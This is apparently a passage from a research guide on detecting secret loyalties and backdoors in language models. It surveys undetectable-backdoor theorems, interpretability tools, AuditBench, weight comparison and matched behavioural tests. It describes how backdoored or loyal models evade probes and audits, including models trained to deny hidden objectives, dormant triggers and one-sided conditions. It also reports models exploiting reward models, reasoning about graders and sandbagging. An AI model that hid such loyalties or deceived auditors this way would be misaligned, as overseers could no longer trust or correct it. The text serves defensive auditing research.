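The figures are standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. In every model, the signal was much weaker on near misses. In two of the four models, it was less than one standard deviation above the average, which an auditor reading hundreds of groups of prompts could easily overlook. Training on near misses may have weakened the signal, and an attacker who wants a selective loyalty has good reason to include them in the training data.

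An auditor with a matched control can compare the two models' activations directly. If the activations match on the test prompts, the probe's result on those prompts provides no evidence either way, and the auditor needs different prompts. Without a control, the auditor cannot tell whether a low score means the model is clean or that the loyalty was dormant and left no trace.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

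Cryptographers have shown that some backdoors would escape every test an auditor could run in a reasonable time. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that hires an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change an application very slightly so that the classifier approves it. The paper proves that no efficient algorithm can detect the backdoor without the key. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem.

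Goldwasser and colleagues prove separate results for black-box and white-box testing. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the white-box result to obfuscated models, which their makers have rewritten to behave the same but reveal as little as possible about how they work.

| Result | Models covered | What the auditor can inspect | Main assumption |
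|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, black-box | Any classifier | Inputs and outputs | Some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse (one-way functions) |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, white-box | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer, whose weights are random and stay untrained | All weights, the training data and the random numbers used | Certain problems about lattices or about finding hidden patterns in random data are hard |
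| *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* | Neural networks, including language models, obfuscated after training | The full obfuscated model | One-way functions exist, and so does a very strong form of obfuscation |

The white-box results cover activation probes, because an auditor who has the weights can compute the activations on any chosen input. If the theorem's assumptions hold, no probe that is practical to train and run could distinguish these backdoored models from clean ones.

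Even in the black-box construction, full access to the model would not help an auditor find an input on which its output differs from the original's. But Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the added mechanism from someone who inspects the weights. An auditor might therefore see that someone had tampered with the model without being able to make it misbehave.

Unlike the networks in the white-box theorem, today's language models have many layers, and training changes the weights in all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their white-box result as a proof of concept, and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that drawing the weights from a known random distribution gives the theorem a clear standard for a clean model. It also notes that using a single layer avoids the problem of carrying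 a signal through several interdependent layers. The obfuscation needed for the third result remains impractical, according to the same paper.

Cryptographic hiding can also work in networks that were not specially designed for it. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss transform, a natural building block of machine learning, is a random linear map that takes vectors to fewer dimensions while roughly preserving the distances between them. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) argues that this transform already has cryptographic properties, and that an attacker can backdoor it regardless of the layers that follow.

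These results depend on a secret key, which limits what they imply for loyalties. Someone with the key has to alter the input to trigger the loyalty, as when an insider plants a passphrase. A loyalty meant to activate by itself, for instance whenever a government asks for advice about a border dispute, must respond to inputs that an auditor can also write. An auditor can guess such a condition despite the cryptography, but may not think of it.

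### When defence is possible

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study an easier task for the defender. Besides the model, the defender receives one particular input and must decide whether it is the trigger. This resembles using a probe to monitor a deployed model, and they chose it because Goldwasser and colleagues had already shown that detecting a backdoor without such an input can be impossible. The task takes the form of a game:

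1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function f, which answers 0 or 1 to each input.
2. A random draw from the distribution determines the trigger, x*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f*, which differs from f on x* but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and must say which.

The random trigger is essential. Suppose every function in the game outputs 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others. An attacker who could choose the trigger could use one of these functions as the clean version and another as the backdoored version. Both would look equally normal, so the defender could do no better than guess.

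With a random trigger and unlimited computing power, the defender's chance of success depends on ε and on d, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the functions the attacker can choose from. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which those functions can produce every possible pattern of answers. The defender samples the suspicious function's answers on other inputs, predicts what a normal function would answer on the input in question, repeats this many times, and raises an alarm if most predictions disagree with the actual answer. Christiano and colleagues' proof implies that this strategy fails at most about 15dε of the time.

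For example, if d is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, the failure rate is at most about 1.5%. If the backdoor affects one input in 10,000, the upper limit rises to 150%, which guarantees nothing. A neural network's VC dimension typically grows at least as fast as its number of weights. For a model with a billion weights, the guarantee would therefore cover only backdoors that affect far fewer than one input in a billion, and many useful loyalties would activate more often than that.

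This strategy also takes far too long to run. Christiano and colleagues prove that a defence with limited computing power exists for any set of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently from examples. They also prove that no such defence works for all programs of reasonable size, assuming that one-way functions and strong obfuscation exist.

Christiano and colleagues' defence for decision trees is the closest to a probe, because it examines how the function reaches its answer. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input, and the defender counts them. On random inputs, a given path of k tests has a probability of 1 in 2ᵏ, so an unusually long path suggests a rare special case. This approach can fail for other kinds of function. The same paper describes a logical formula that differs from a clean one on a single input, yet on random inputs each of its parts receives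 every combination of values at least one time in eight, so a monitor that checked each part separately for rare values would not detect the difference.

None of the positive results applies directly to a secret loyalty, because the attacker chooses an activation condition that suits the principal rather than being assigned one at random.

### No general guarantee, but no proof of undetectability

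If the cryptographic assumptions hold, the white-box theorems provide a counterexample to any general guarantee that some efficient probe can find every loyalty in every model. Cryptographers take these assumptions seriously. They use lattice problems, for instance, as the basis of encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.

Showing that loyalties are undetectable in practice would require much more, namely a proof that an attacker can hide a useful loyalty in a large, fully trained language model so that no feasible test could distinguish that model from a clean one. Researchers made the loyalties discussed so far by fine-tuning models on examples, a method that comes with no such proof. Goldwasser and colleagues themselves suspect that backdoors installed by poisoning training data would usually be detectable, because existing statistical methods can pick up the patterns they leave.

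Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce formal obfuscation by accident, but that a trained model could well be obfuscated in a looser sense. Researchers already find it hard to work out how ordinary models compute their answers. A secret loyalty could be even harder to work out, since the attacker can obscure it on purpose.

The theorems also assume that the auditor lacks some information about how the model was made. In Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box attack, the attacker follows the agreed training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. A client who supplied those numbers and verified the rest of the training could rule the attack out. Christiano and colleagues similarly note that a defender who knew the secret used to build their hardest example could easily find its trigger. But verification works best when the outside company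 provides only computing power, and is much harder when the company also designs the training, as the developers of leading AI models do.

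## Looking inside by other means when the probe is silent

A probe can miss a loyalty because its builder has to choose in advance what to test for. An auditor with white-box access can also use methods that don't require guessing who the principal is: translating the suspect model's activations into words, comparing the model with an earlier version, or searching the suspect model for traces of its training data.

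### Translating activations into words

The simplest method is the logit lens. A language model normally turns only its final activation into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to an activation h from an earlier layer:

p = softmax(U · norm(h)).

Here norm is the rescaling the model applies to its final activation, U is the matrix that gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax converts the scores to probabilities. The auditor then reads the most probable tokens. If a politician's name ranks highly at a middle layer but never appears in the answer, the auditor has a candidate principal without training a probe for anyone.

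A sparse autoencoder splits an activation into parts. It is a small network that researchers train to approximate each activation as a sum,

h ≈ b + a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₙfₙ,

where each f is a fixed direction, or "feature", and each a measures how active that feature is. There are usually many thousands of features, but training pushes almost all the a's to zero on any given token. Somebody then has to label the features, usually by having a language model read the texts on which each one is most active. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that a label that works well on one set of data may fail on another.

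An auditor also needs a way to pick out the features worth reading. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, rank them by

score = (average activation on the chosen tokens) × log(1/d),

where d is the share of tokens in a large body of text on which the feature is active. A feature with an average activation of 3 that is active on a tenth of all tokens scores about 6.9. One with an average of only 1 that is active on one token in 100,000 scores about 11.5. The formula therefore favours rare features, such as one for a particular politician, over common ones, such as one for punctuation.

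The logit lens and sparse autoencoders both leave the auditor to recognise which outputs matter. No single token means "choose the answer that helps this company", so the logit lens might show the company's name but not how the model uses it. Sparse autoencoders take a lot of compute to train, so auditors often use an existing one trained on the original model. That autoencoder may have no feature for something that fine-tuning added.

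### Secrets that the model isn't using

Cywiński and colleagues tested these methods on three kinds of model organism:

- "Taboo" models give hints about a secret word but never say it.
- "User Gender" models give answers that assume the user is a woman, or a man, but deny knowing the user's gender.
- A "Secret Side Constraint" model follows an instruction written in Base64, a standard text encoding, but won't reveal what the instruction is.

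The auditor was a smaller language model. It was given one prompt, the reply and the output of one technique, then had to guess the secret. It was told in advance what kind of secret to look for, which made its task much easier than a real audit.

On ordinary prompts, the logit lens and the sparse autoencoder both raised the auditor's success rate in most settings. The same information from the original models, which had no secret, generally didn't help, which shows that the clues came from the secret and not from the auditor having more to read. The exception was the encoded instruction, which the original model could partly decode.

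The white-box methods did less well when the auditor asked for the secret directly. A model can refuse to answer "What is your secret?" without using the secret at all, so its activations may contain no trace of it. The most effective technique was prefilling, a black-box method in which the auditor writes the start of the model's reply ("My secret is:") and lets the model continue. A variant has the model write the user's next message. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time on the gender and encoded-instruction models. Almost no technique worked on direct prompts to the Taboo models.

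In an earlier draft of the study, white-box methods looked much better on the Taboo models. Cywiński and colleagues then added unrelated conversations to the training data, ten for every example that taught the secret, and most of that advantage disappeared. They concluded that the original training had made the models unrealistically easy to read, which agrees with what Minder and colleagues found about diluted training data.

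An auditor should therefore record activations while the model does a task where the loyalty would matter, such as choosing between the principal and a rival, because asking whether the model is loyal may leave the loyalty dormant. Prefilling's success may also not carry over to loyalties, because these secrets were single facts. Lamerton and Roger used prefilling too, and had no verified detections until the auditor knew who the principal was.

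### Models that describe activations

Some researchers train a language model to describe another model's activations in plain English. An activation oracle takes an activation as input and answers questions about it. A natural language autoencoder describes the activation without needing a question. One part writes the description, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training minimises the squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations, which favours descriptions that include whatever helps the rebuilding.

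These tools can reveal things nobody thought to look for. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes how Anthropic used one during the training of Claude Opus 4.8. It revealed cases where the model seemed to be reasoning about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the output mentioned grading. A probe would have detected this only if someone had trained it to.

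Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether descriptions of a model's activations contain information that the model doesn't report. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blog author's age, a book's period and an essay writer's native language. Under almost all of 32 wordings of the question, Qwen did better when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so giving the same transcripts to a stronger model may sometimes reveal more than examining the suspect model's internals.

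Like probes, describers depend on which layer and token they read. For six Taboo models, descriptions of early layers named the secret word more reliably than those of layer 24, even though Bazzani and Mossing had trained the describer on layer 24. The word showed up mostly in activations at the start of the reply, so averaging over many tokens hid it. When Qwen made up a fact, averaging made the signs of invention easier to detect, because they were spread over the whole invented passage. An auditor doesn't know in advance which pattern a loyalty would follow, so they should try both single tokens and averages.

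Descriptions also contain many false claims. Bazzani and Mossing reduced these by rewarding accurate claims at the end of training, but when they did so throughout, the descriptions became vague. A describer might also ignore the activation and guess from the nearby text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) provides some evidence against this. Its describers, trained on four original models, named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions in fine-tuned copies that never say the word. The describers couldn't have taken the word from the copies' replies, though they might have worked it out from the hints. This result is useful to auditors, who often receive a fine-tuned copy and lack the resources to train a new describer for it.

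A description may omit a loyalty because the information is missing from the activation, because it doesn't help to rebuild the activation, or because the describer hasn't learned to report it. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests, descriptions mentioned plausible methods for solving mathematics problems less often as training went on, even though the rebuilt activations kept improving. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment in which descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. If a good probe for the right property has found nothing, a describer probably won't either.

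Describers seem especially weak at judging whether the model would have answered differently if somebody else had stood to benefit, which is the question that matters most for a loyalty. Bazzani and Mossing showed Qwen multiple-choice questions with a misleading mark beside a wrong answer, then used descriptions to judge whether the mark had caused Qwen's mistake. None of their improvements to the describer made these judgements better. They also cite work by Karvonen and colleagues, in which several activation-based methods were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. This may be because activations contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances.

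### Two tests of whole audits

So far the question has been whether a tool reveals a secret of a known kind, but a real auditor also has to decide what to investigate and recognise the answer. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* with a blind game in which four teams investigated a model. The researchers had trained it to exploit errors in reward models, which score answers during training in place of human raters. For example, it had learned that reward models favour chocolate in recipes, even where it doesn't belong. It had also learned to conceal its objective.

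Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their techniques included sparse autoencoders, attacks on the model's behaviour and analysis of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model inputs and read its outputs, and it failed. This is good evidence that fuller access helps, but not that access to activations was decisive, because the fourth team also lacked the training data. One model and four teams are also too few to estimate a detection rate.

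In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat the test many times. The benchmark has 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B, covering 14 hidden behaviours, each installed in four ways. All the models were trained not to confess. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool and ended each investigation with ten guesses. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

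| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion without the chat format, with varied prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with varied prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with varied prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Adding an "honesty" direction to the activations (white-box) | 22.3% |

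The other four white-box tools were the logit lens, sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and a second way of altering activations. All four did worse overall than the three black-box tools with a helper. Whether the white-box tools helped at all depended on how the researchers had trained the models. On average, the five white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had learned not to confess by imitating safe replies. When the models had learned the behaviour from example conversations, the tools changed the rate by less than one percentage point. On models whose training had also penalised confessions, the tools lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points.

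Surprisingly, training models not to confess also weakened tools that read activations. In an online discussion of *AuditBench*, one commenter said this meaningfully lowered their confidence in this kind of interpretability for auditing. Another replied that it is mainly evidence against current tools, since white-box methods are a very broad class.

The tools' design may partly explain their weak results. The logit lens, sparse autoencoder and oracle tools all read activations from 50 general-purpose prompts, and the agent could not choose others. A behaviour that depends on a particular topic or user would often have been inactive on those prompts, as the secrets were when Cywiński and colleagues asked about them directly. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence of how well the tools would work on prompts about a candidate principal.

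The agent also made poor use of good evidence. A sparse autoencoder showed features about competitive programming in a model that cheated on coding tests, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. The honesty direction made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false admissions. A more capable investigator might benefit more from the same tools.

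One of the 14 behaviours is a secret loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues list it in their blog post on the benchmark among the behaviours that ordinary prompting often fails to elicit at all. They had tuned their tools on six behaviours, including this one, so its results may slightly overstate how well the tools work.

Another behaviour is a better guide to loyalties that activate only under narrow conditions. Models with this behaviour gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everybody else. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find this. When the agent used the helper to make a model write its users' messages, the model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, presumably because its training conversations had contained such users. The agent then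 compared how the model treated people from different companies, and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models that had not been penalised for confessing.

White-box tools did help with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs without them, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle, though it succeeded in 15 with each of two of the black-box tools.

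All 56 models had a hidden behaviour, so these success rates don't show how often the agent would wrongly report one in a model that had none. Allowing ten guesses also makes the agent look more useful than it would be in practice, since a real auditor would have to test each guess.

### Training a model to report on itself

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to get a suspect model to describe its own training. Using hundreds of models that have known behaviours and share a base model, they train one small set of extra weights that makes each model describe its behaviour when asked. An auditor can then add the same weights to a new model from that base.

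Shenoy and colleagues report that the AuditBench agent succeeded 59% of the time with this tool, compared with 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best white-box tool. These figures seem to predate a correction to the benchmark, in which Sheshadri and colleagues fixed faulty training data and retrained some of the models. The agent now succeeds 58% of the time with the best black-box tool, so this tool's lead may be very small.

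The adapter's reports can also leave out the objective behind a model's behaviour. On a replica of the reward-exploiting model from Marks and colleagues' game, the adapter elicited 16 of 52 trained or learned behaviours but never the objective. A loyal model might similarly report that it praises a company's products without revealing that it serves the company.

False reports are common too. On the two sandbagging models from Taylor and colleagues' game, 33.0% of the adapter's responses described some kind of sandbagging, but so did 15.8% of its responses on models that didn't sandbag. When the hidden behaviour was already present in the model on which the researchers had built the adapter, the rate of correct reports for two behaviours fell from 22–26% to 8–10%. This would matter if an insider had installed a loyalty before the base model was finished.

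### Comparing the suspect with an earlier version

An auditor who has an earlier version of the model can subtract its activations from the current model's. Comparing activations was enough for Minder and colleagues' agent to work out the purpose of most narrow fine-tuning, and Haselhorst and colleagues use a stand-in when no clean version exists. In *Who's the Evil Twin?*, Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025) show that explaining a difference can be much harder than finding one. Their blue team had to work out which of two similar models had a hidden behaviour, and what that behaviour was.

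In one round, the compromised language model recommended fake cures for incurable diseases. The team immediately saw that one of the two models had extra fine-tuning weights, but scaling these weights up and down revealed nothing about their purpose. Even with hints, the team did not work out what the model had learned.

Another round involved a small Gemma model that subtly promoted Tide laundry detergent, which is close to a narrow loyalty to a company. The team found clues by chatting with the models, using prompts that a hint had suggested. For example, one model invented companies with Tide-themed names and promoted the brand in response to prompts containing emoji. The team also tried breaking the model's internals into their main components, disabling parts of the model and comparing token scores, but all three methods failed, even with the hint.

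The blue team succeeded without hints when a language model's secret instructions were in its prompt, because it could trick the model into repeating them. Balappanawar and colleagues concluded that auditors needed some hint about where to look when the behaviour was in the weights. Auditors who suspect a hidden loyalty could use a list of candidate principals as that hint. But the study had only a few rounds with small language models, so it can't show that hints are always necessary.

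Comparing a suspect model's weights with the original's requires no prompts, so it can reveal a change even if the loyalty stays dormant on every test input. If all the weights match, nobody has changed them since the original. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, reliable detection of edited weights requires this comparison, and no scan can prove a model safe. Microsoft therefore recommends comparing every version of a model with its declared base before deployment and after each update.

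If the weights do differ, the pattern of changes can help distinguish legitimate fine-tuning, which changes weights broadly, from direct edits, which tend to make large changes in a few places. But a loyalty installed by fine-tuning would also change weights broadly, so it might look legitimate. The comparison also depends on the original being clean, so it is better at catching tampering between the developer and the user than at catching a loyalty that the developer's staff installed before release.

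### Searching for memorised data and triggers

Language models memorise some of their training data, and a model may repeat that data even when the condition that activates its loyalty is absent. An auditor may therefore be able to learn about the loyalty without first activating it the way the invented Anthropic users did in AuditBench.

A scanner that Microsoft announced in February 2026 uses memorisation to look for backdoors. As The Hacker News reports, the scanner first gets the model to reproduce memorised text and picks out suspicious strings. It then scores each string for signs that it is a trigger, and returns a ranked list. The scoring draws on three observations:

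- a trigger produces an unusual pattern of attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens, in which the model processes the trigger largely in isolation;
- a trigger makes the output much less random;
- partial or approximate versions of a trigger often work too.

The scanner needs the model's files but no retraining and no prior knowledge of the backdoor. Microsoft says it has a low false-positive rate. It works best on backdoors with a fixed output, and a short calculation shows why. The randomness of the next token can be measured by its entropy,

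H = −Σ p(v) log p(v).

If a model would normally choose evenly among 50 tokens, the entropy is log 50, or about 3.9 nats. A trigger that forces one token reduces the entropy to zero, and one that forces a fixed reply does this at each token of the reply.

Suppose a clean model would recommend each of four suppliers equally often. Its entropy at the supplier's name would be about 1.39 nats. If a loyal model recommends its principal 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, its entropy there is still about 0.94 nats, and the rest of its reply can be as varied as usual. A broad loyalty would be even harder to spot from entropy, because the model could help the principal in a different way in each conversation.

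The scanner also searches for a trigger string, but a whole subject, such as sanctions, may trigger a loyalty. Memorised text could still reveal the subject, but an auditor would have to read it for signs of favouritism instead of relying on the scanner's ranking.

The table shows what an auditor can conclude if each method finds nothing.

| Method | Access needed | What its silence rules out |
|---|---|---|
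| Logit lens | Activations and the model's output matrix | A telltale word ranking highly at the layers and tokens checked |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations and a sparse autoencoder that fits the model | Strong activity in relevant, correctly labelled features on the tested prompts |
| Activation oracle or natural language autoencoder | Activations and a trained describer | Very little, because descriptions can omit what the activations contain |
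| Introspection adapter | Weights, and many models with known behaviours from the same base | Very little, because loyal models may still fail to report the loyalty |
| Comparison of activations | Activations from the suspect and an earlier version | Large changes since that version on the tested prompts |
| Comparison of weights | Both sets of weights | Any change since the original, if the weights are identical |
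| Search for memorised data and triggers | Model files | Some backdoors with a fixed trigger and a fixed output, but few loyalties that choose their own actions |

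## Testing for what behaviour alone reveals

Strictly speaking, no loyalty exists only in a model's behaviour, because one that changes an answer must also change the computation behind it. But auditors can't yet read most of that computation. For now, they can establish some of the most important facts about a loyalty only from outputs:

- Whether a preference guides the model's choices. 2vane's probe could separate a loyal model from its control, but only a behavioural test showed that the loyal model's preference ignored the stakes.
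- Whom an action benefits. This depends partly on facts outside the model. Advice to delay a merger could help the principal or its rival, depending on the market, and the model may be wrong about which.
- Whether the model has a small tilt. If it picks the principal in 55% of decisions where a fair model would do so in 50%, no single answer will look suspicious.
- What the model does with tools, search results and long tasks, where small choices can add up and the model meets text that no auditor wrote.

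A model's behaviour in ordinary chat is a poor guide to its behaviour on long tasks. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model learned to cheat during training on coding tasks and then misbehaved more widely. After further safety training, the model looked well behaved in chat tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

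### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's views

The best-known case in a deployed model depended on a search tool. In July 2025, the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked Grok 4 about Israel and Palestine and found that 54 of the 64 citations in its answer concerned Elon Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). Willison (2025), in *Grok*, got a similar result on his first attempt, when he asked which side Grok supported and told it to answer in one word. Grok wrote in its visible reasoning that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence", then searched Musk's posts on X and answered "Israel". Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* reports that TechCrunch saw similar searches on questions about abortion and immigration.

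The behaviour was inconsistent. When another user asked Willison's question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok ignored the one-word limit and wrote a long comparison of both sides' arguments. Grok did not mention Musk when asked about the best type of mango, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). An auditor who used the "should one" wording might have missed the behaviour.

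xAI puts standing instructions, called a system prompt, before each conversation with Grok. They told Grok to look for sources representing all sides of a controversy, but did not tell it to consult Musk. Willison guessed that Grok looked up Musk's opinions when asked for its own because it knew that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI. xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July, saying the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. xAI added an instruction to the system prompt that answers must come from independent analysis. According to The Decoder, xAI had also said it was working on a fix to the model itself.

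Experiments on other models make this explanation plausible. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) asked models to match positive and negative words with the names of AI models. On its public website, GPT-4o favoured its own name over Gemini's 98% of the time. Through OpenAI's programming interface, where it seemed to have no information about which model it was, the figure was 53%. This rose to 94% when the researchers told it that it was ChatGPT, and fell to 0.2% when they told it that it was Gemini. Models also favoured their own companies and chief executives. A model can therefore favour its owner without anyone intending it, although matching words is very different from searching for the owner's politics.

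None of this proves that Grok's behaviour was unintended. Deliberate training could have produced the same searches, and xAI had an obvious interest in denying it. The company had not published a system card, a document in which developers usually describe a model's training and testing. Grok searched openly, which is some evidence against deliberate training because a competent attacker would probably have trained it to hide the searches, though an incompetent one might not have.

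It is also unclear how much Musk's views affected the answers. To find out, a tester could replace the search results with posts in which Musk appears to take the opposite position, then see whether Grok's answer changes. The tester could also tell Grok that a different company built it. If Grok then searched for that company's owner, xAI's explanation would look stronger. If it kept searching for Musk, investigators would have reason to look for something in its training specific to him. Even then, they would need training records or testimony to establish what anyone at xAI intended.

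### Building a matched test

A matched test compares how a model treats two parties in the same situation. Suppose the auditor suspects loyalty to a company that makes water pumps. The test could work as follows:

1. Write decisions that matter to the parties and that a sensible adviser could make either way. For example, a city must choose between a cheaper pump and one with a longer warranty.
2. Put the suspected principal's name on one bid and a comparable company's name on the other. Then swap the names and leave everything else unchanged.
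3. Vary the stakes, for instance by making the contract worth $10,000 in one version and $100 million in another. This shows whether any favouritism grows with what the principal has to gain, which is what 2vane's regression measured.
4. Randomise which bid comes first, and start a new conversation for each decision.
5. Record which party each answer benefits. If the answers are long, replace the names with neutral labels before a judge reads them, so that the judge's own opinion of the companies can't affect the score.

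Swapping the names prevents differences between the bids from looking like loyalty. If the model always prefers the longer warranty, each company wins once and the two results cancel out.

A loyal model might also help its principal without ever recommending it. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* points out that the model might do much better work for the principal than for others. The auditor should give the model identical tasks, such as finding security flaws in a piece of code, for different clients and compare the quality of the work and how often the model refuses. The tasks should be ordinary, because even clean models produced loyal-looking outputs when Lamerton and Roger used extreme prompts.

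Choosing the comparison party is harder when the suspected principal is real. A clean model may have learned from news reports that one company makes unreliable pumps, so it may not pick each company half the time. The auditor can use several comparison companies or run the same decisions on a clean model. The auditor should also test with the system prompt that real users get, since GPT-4o's preference for its own name almost disappeared without it. Testing for a preference for the model's own developer requires a stricter comparison than 50%, because Lehr and colleagues found that such preferences are common.

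There is little evidence yet on how effective matched tests are at finding hidden loyalties. In one audit from Apart Research's July hackathon, a participant tested a 7B model organism supplied by the organisers. When asked directly, the model denied having any hidden loyalty. But in business and legal scenarios that were identical except for the company named, it recommended strict scrutiny for a comparison company and made excuses for market concentration when the scenario named the target company. This result is encouraging but has not been replicated.

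### How many decisions the test needs

A small tilt takes many decisions to detect. Suppose a fair model would pick the suspected principal 50% of the time and the suspect picks it 55% of the time. With n independent decisions, the standard error of the observed share is about 0.5/√n. For an 80% chance of detecting the tilt with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the tilt must be about 2.8 standard errors. Of these, 1.96 are needed for statistical significance and 0.84 for the 80% chance of reaching it. Therefore

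0.05 = 2.8 × 0.5/√n,

which gives n = (2.8 × 0.5/0.05)² = 784.

| Share of decisions in which the model picks the principal | Decisions needed |
|---|---|
| 51% | 19,600 |
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 784 |
| 60% | 196 |
| 70% | 49 |

With 100 decisions, the test would detect a 55% tilt about 17% of the time. A 90% chance of detecting it would take about 1,050 decisions. If the auditor compares the suspect with a clean model, instead of assuming that a fair model would pick the principal half the time, the auditor needs about 1,570 decisions from each model because both measurements contain random error.

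Asking about each decision twice, with the names swapped, can reduce the number of answers needed. Let q be the share of decisions in which the same company wins both times. Detecting a 55% tilt then takes about 784q decisions. If the model's two answers are unrelated, q is 0.5 and the auditor needs 392 decisions, or 784 answers, as before. If the model usually picks the same bid whoever makes it, q might be 0.2, and 157 decisions, or 314 answers, would be enough. The auditor can't lower q at will by making one bid much better, because a slight preference for the principal would then rarely change the outcome, and the tilt would shrink too.

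Rewording the same decision adds less information than writing a new one. If each decision has m wordings and the correlation between their answers is ρ, the total number of answers needed grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With six wordings of each decision and a correlation of 0.5, the auditor would need 3.5 times as many answers, or about 2,740 from 457 decisions instead of 784 from 784 decisions. Kaplan uses six wordings of each question and treats the question as the independent unit when calculating error bars.

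Kaplan also runs a null test by asking the same model the same questions twice. On one set of questions, 2 of 40 such comparisons had 95% intervals that excluded zero, as expected by chance. Most of the noise came from the models' randomness, and the AI that classified the answers contributed only 2% to 16% of the variability. Asking more questions would therefore have improved precision far more than using a better classifier.

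An auditor who doesn't know the principal has to test many candidates. With 25 candidates, keeping the overall false-positive rate near 5% means testing each one at the 0.2% level, which takes about 1,550 decisions per candidate and 39,000 in total. With 500 candidates, the total is about 1.1 million. The auditor can reuse the decisions for every candidate by changing the names, so testing more candidates mainly takes more compute to run the model.

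If the principal wins exactly half of 784 decisions, the 95% interval for its win rate runs from 46.5% to 53.5%. The auditor can then rule out an average tilt of 5 points on decisions like these, but not a tilt of 2 points.

### Testing both sides of a condition

If a loyalty has an activation condition, the auditor must also choose which prompts to compare. *One-Sided Gates*, another project from the July hackathon, shows how the obvious comparison can fail. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to recommend software from Quillory, one of six fictional vendors, to users in regulated industries such as banking and healthcare. A model with no preference would pick Quillory 16.7% of the time.

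The table compares the project's main loyal model, described in *r2_data* (bookxd, 2026), with the no-loyalty reference model in *c0_matched* (bookxd, 2026). The researchers used 59 base prompts and changed one detail at a time.

| Prompt | Loyal model | Reference model |
|---|---|---|
| No industry named | Picks Quillory 79.7% of the time | Picks Quillory 17.2% of the time |
| Regulated industry from the training data | 1.7 points lower | 1.7 points lower |
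| Other regulated industry | 5.2 points lower | 5.2 points higher |
| Unregulated industry, such as landscape gardening | 37.3 points lower | 3.4 points lower |

The loyal model learned to favour Quillory by default and to do so much less for users in unregulated industries. This decrease was the only statistically significant change in the table (p = 0.00003). The obvious test, which checks whether naming a regulated industry makes the model favour Quillory more, finds no increase, so the loyalty appears to have no condition. Across four versions of the model trained with five times the original budget, testing only for increases found one conditional loyalty, while testing for both increases and decreases found all four.

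The obvious test misses the condition but can still reveal the loyalty. When the prompt named no industry, the loyal model picked Quillory 79.7% of the time, compared with 17.2% for the reference model. Even when the prompt named an unregulated industry, the loyal model picked Quillory about 42% of the time. Anyone who swapped the vendors' names would have noticed the preference. But an auditor who only compares "on" and "off" prompts may find no difference and wrongly conclude that the model is fair.

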